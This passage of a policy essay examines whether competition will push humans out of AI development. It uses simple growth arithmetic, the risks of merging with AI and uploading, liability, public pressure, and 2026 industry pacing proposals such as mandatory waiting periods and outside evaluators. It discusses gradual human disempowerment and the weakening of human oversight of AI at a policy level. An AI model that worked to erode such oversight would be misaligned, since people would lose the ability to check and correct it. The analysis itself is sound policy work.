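Even if people make the loop safer, competition may push them out of it. Suppose two companies have equally good AI systems, and each round of machine work takes a month and improves the systems by 10 per cent. One company adds a month of human review, so its rounds take two months. After a year, its systems are 1.8 times as good as at the start, and its rival's are 3.1 times as good. For the company to keep up, its reviewers would have to raise the gain per round from 10 to 21 per cent, because the rival completes two rounds in the same time and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

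More generally, if a round takes T months and improves the systems by a proportion g, the rate of progress is

ln(1 + g) / T.

People speed up the work only if they raise this figure. A person can therefore make every round better and still slow the company down. This happens sooner as machines get faster.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to companies that don't. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to institutions in general. Those that regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will remove it, and people will eventually lack the expertise to challenge the machines' decisions. This loss could begin early, since few people will spend years training for work they expect machines to do.

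The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #197* that many people in a recent debate opposed handing the future over to AI but recognised that very strong forces would push towards it. The calculation above leaves out some forces that push the other way. It assumes that the fastest company wins, but customers may prefer a slower company whose products fail less often. A serious accident might also ruin a company that had stopped checking.

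The plan to keep people competitive through brain-computer interfaces has the same problem, which is why its final stage is silicon alone. According to McConaghy's *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a silicon "co-brain" offers at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological brain. If the brain supplies one unit of computing power and the silicon 100, removing the brain reduces the total by only about 1 per cent. If the silicon also has to wait for the brain, the system might work faster without the brain.

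McConaghy answers that "it's all still you", because people treat the tools they use, such as a bicycle, as part of themselves. He may be right about personal identity, but the system left at the end is still entirely machine.

### Torres's objection to merging

Émile Torres objects that a merge of this kind would not save humanity. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) describes uploaded minds that have no bodies, never age and share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals break down. Torres argues that they would be so different from us that we would classify them as a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* therefore concludes that the merge Altman proposes to avoid human extinction would cause it.

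The objection applies better to the end of McConaghy's sequence than to its beginning. Someone with an implant is still a living human being, and so is someone whose best friend is a chatbot, which Altman also counts as merging. Truthdig says that befriending a chatbot is not a true merge and that Altman really means uploading. This reading has some support, because Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, though he called this the "full-on-crazy version".

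If everyone uploaded themselves, *Homo sapiens* would indeed be extinct. How bad that would be depends partly on whether an upload is the person it came from and whether everyone freely chose to upload. Torres also expects the rich to keep everyone else from uploading, citing their gated communities and bunkers. These may reflect billionaires' attitudes, but they aren't evidence of what uploading would cost or whether governments would provide it.

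Competition could make uploading hard to refuse even if everyone had access to it. If uploaded workers did the same jobs faster and more cheaply, people who kept their bodies would lose their incomes. They would need property or public support to keep living as humans.

### Law, liability and the public

A law could stop companies from gaining an advantage by removing people, if it covered every company and regulators enforced it. But it would have to require more than a signature or a document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the rules without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's AI law, SB 53, and another policy that it follows "for real".

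Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to keep reviewers who prevent harm. This incentive weakens when the harm would cost more than the company can pay. Suppose an accident would cost $500 billion and the company has only $200 billion. If reviewers reduce the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point, they save society an expected $5 billion a year but save the company only $2 billion. If the delay they cause costs the company $3 billion a year, it will do better financially without them. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone.

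The public might also insist on human decisions. Many people would want a human judge at their trial, even if a machine made fewer mistakes. This preference protects jobs where people can see who is deciding. It protects AI researchers less, because someone using a chatbot can't tell whether a person reviewed its training. A company could advertise that humans had approved its models, but customers would have trouble checking how careful the review was.

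Voters may therefore have more influence than customers. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how existing public anger at data centres and AI companies combined with fears about safety after the Hugging Face incident. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

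### Agreeing on a pace

If each company would slow down only when its rivals did, they need a way to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want to be able to slow down later and are not asking for a slowdown now. Zvi reproduces the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures.

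The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

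In September, Amodei went further and called for the companies to slow down. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider agreement, including with China. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace themselves and also promised to admit evaluators.

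Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, the Associated Press reported, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his evaluators. By November, METR had assessed Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced its own arrangements for evaluators. Zvi thinks both commitments fell short of the employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their trade secrets.

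Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before they train or internally use a new leading model, as well as before they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
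3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models would have to meet safety and security standards that matched their abilities, or the authorities could stop their training or use.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research to make the next one more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research during that time if it judges internal use safe. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait.

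Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports that the company had paused the general release of new leading models and used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research continued.

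These measures show that a company can slow itself down under competitive pressure, at least for several weeks, but not that it could do so for years. The industry as a whole had not stopped. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November. Casar argued that slowing development was not enough, while Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

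A legal waiting period could weaken the competitive pressure to drop human reviewers. In the earlier example, a month of review doubled the length of each round and put the careful company behind. If both companies had to wait two months between rounds, the careful one could do its review during the wait. Each round would then take three months at either company, and the one that dismissed its reviewers would save only their wages. This is the best answer to the competitive argument, since it removes the speed advantage of dropping people without requiring them to work as fast as machines.

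Such a rule would be hard to design and enforce. Amodei's would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Regulators would need a way to measure progress, but the researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI has since suggested measuring progress by how well its base models predict text. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) warn in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* that agreements between companies may conflict with competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support.

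Other countries would also have to accept the rule or start far enough behind. Suppose the companies that follow it are twice as advanced as a foreign rival and improve by 10 per cent every three months, while the rival improves by 10 per cent every month. The rival would catch up in about 11 months. That would give people most of a year to study the new systems. After that, they would need an agreement with the rival or a way to slow it down.
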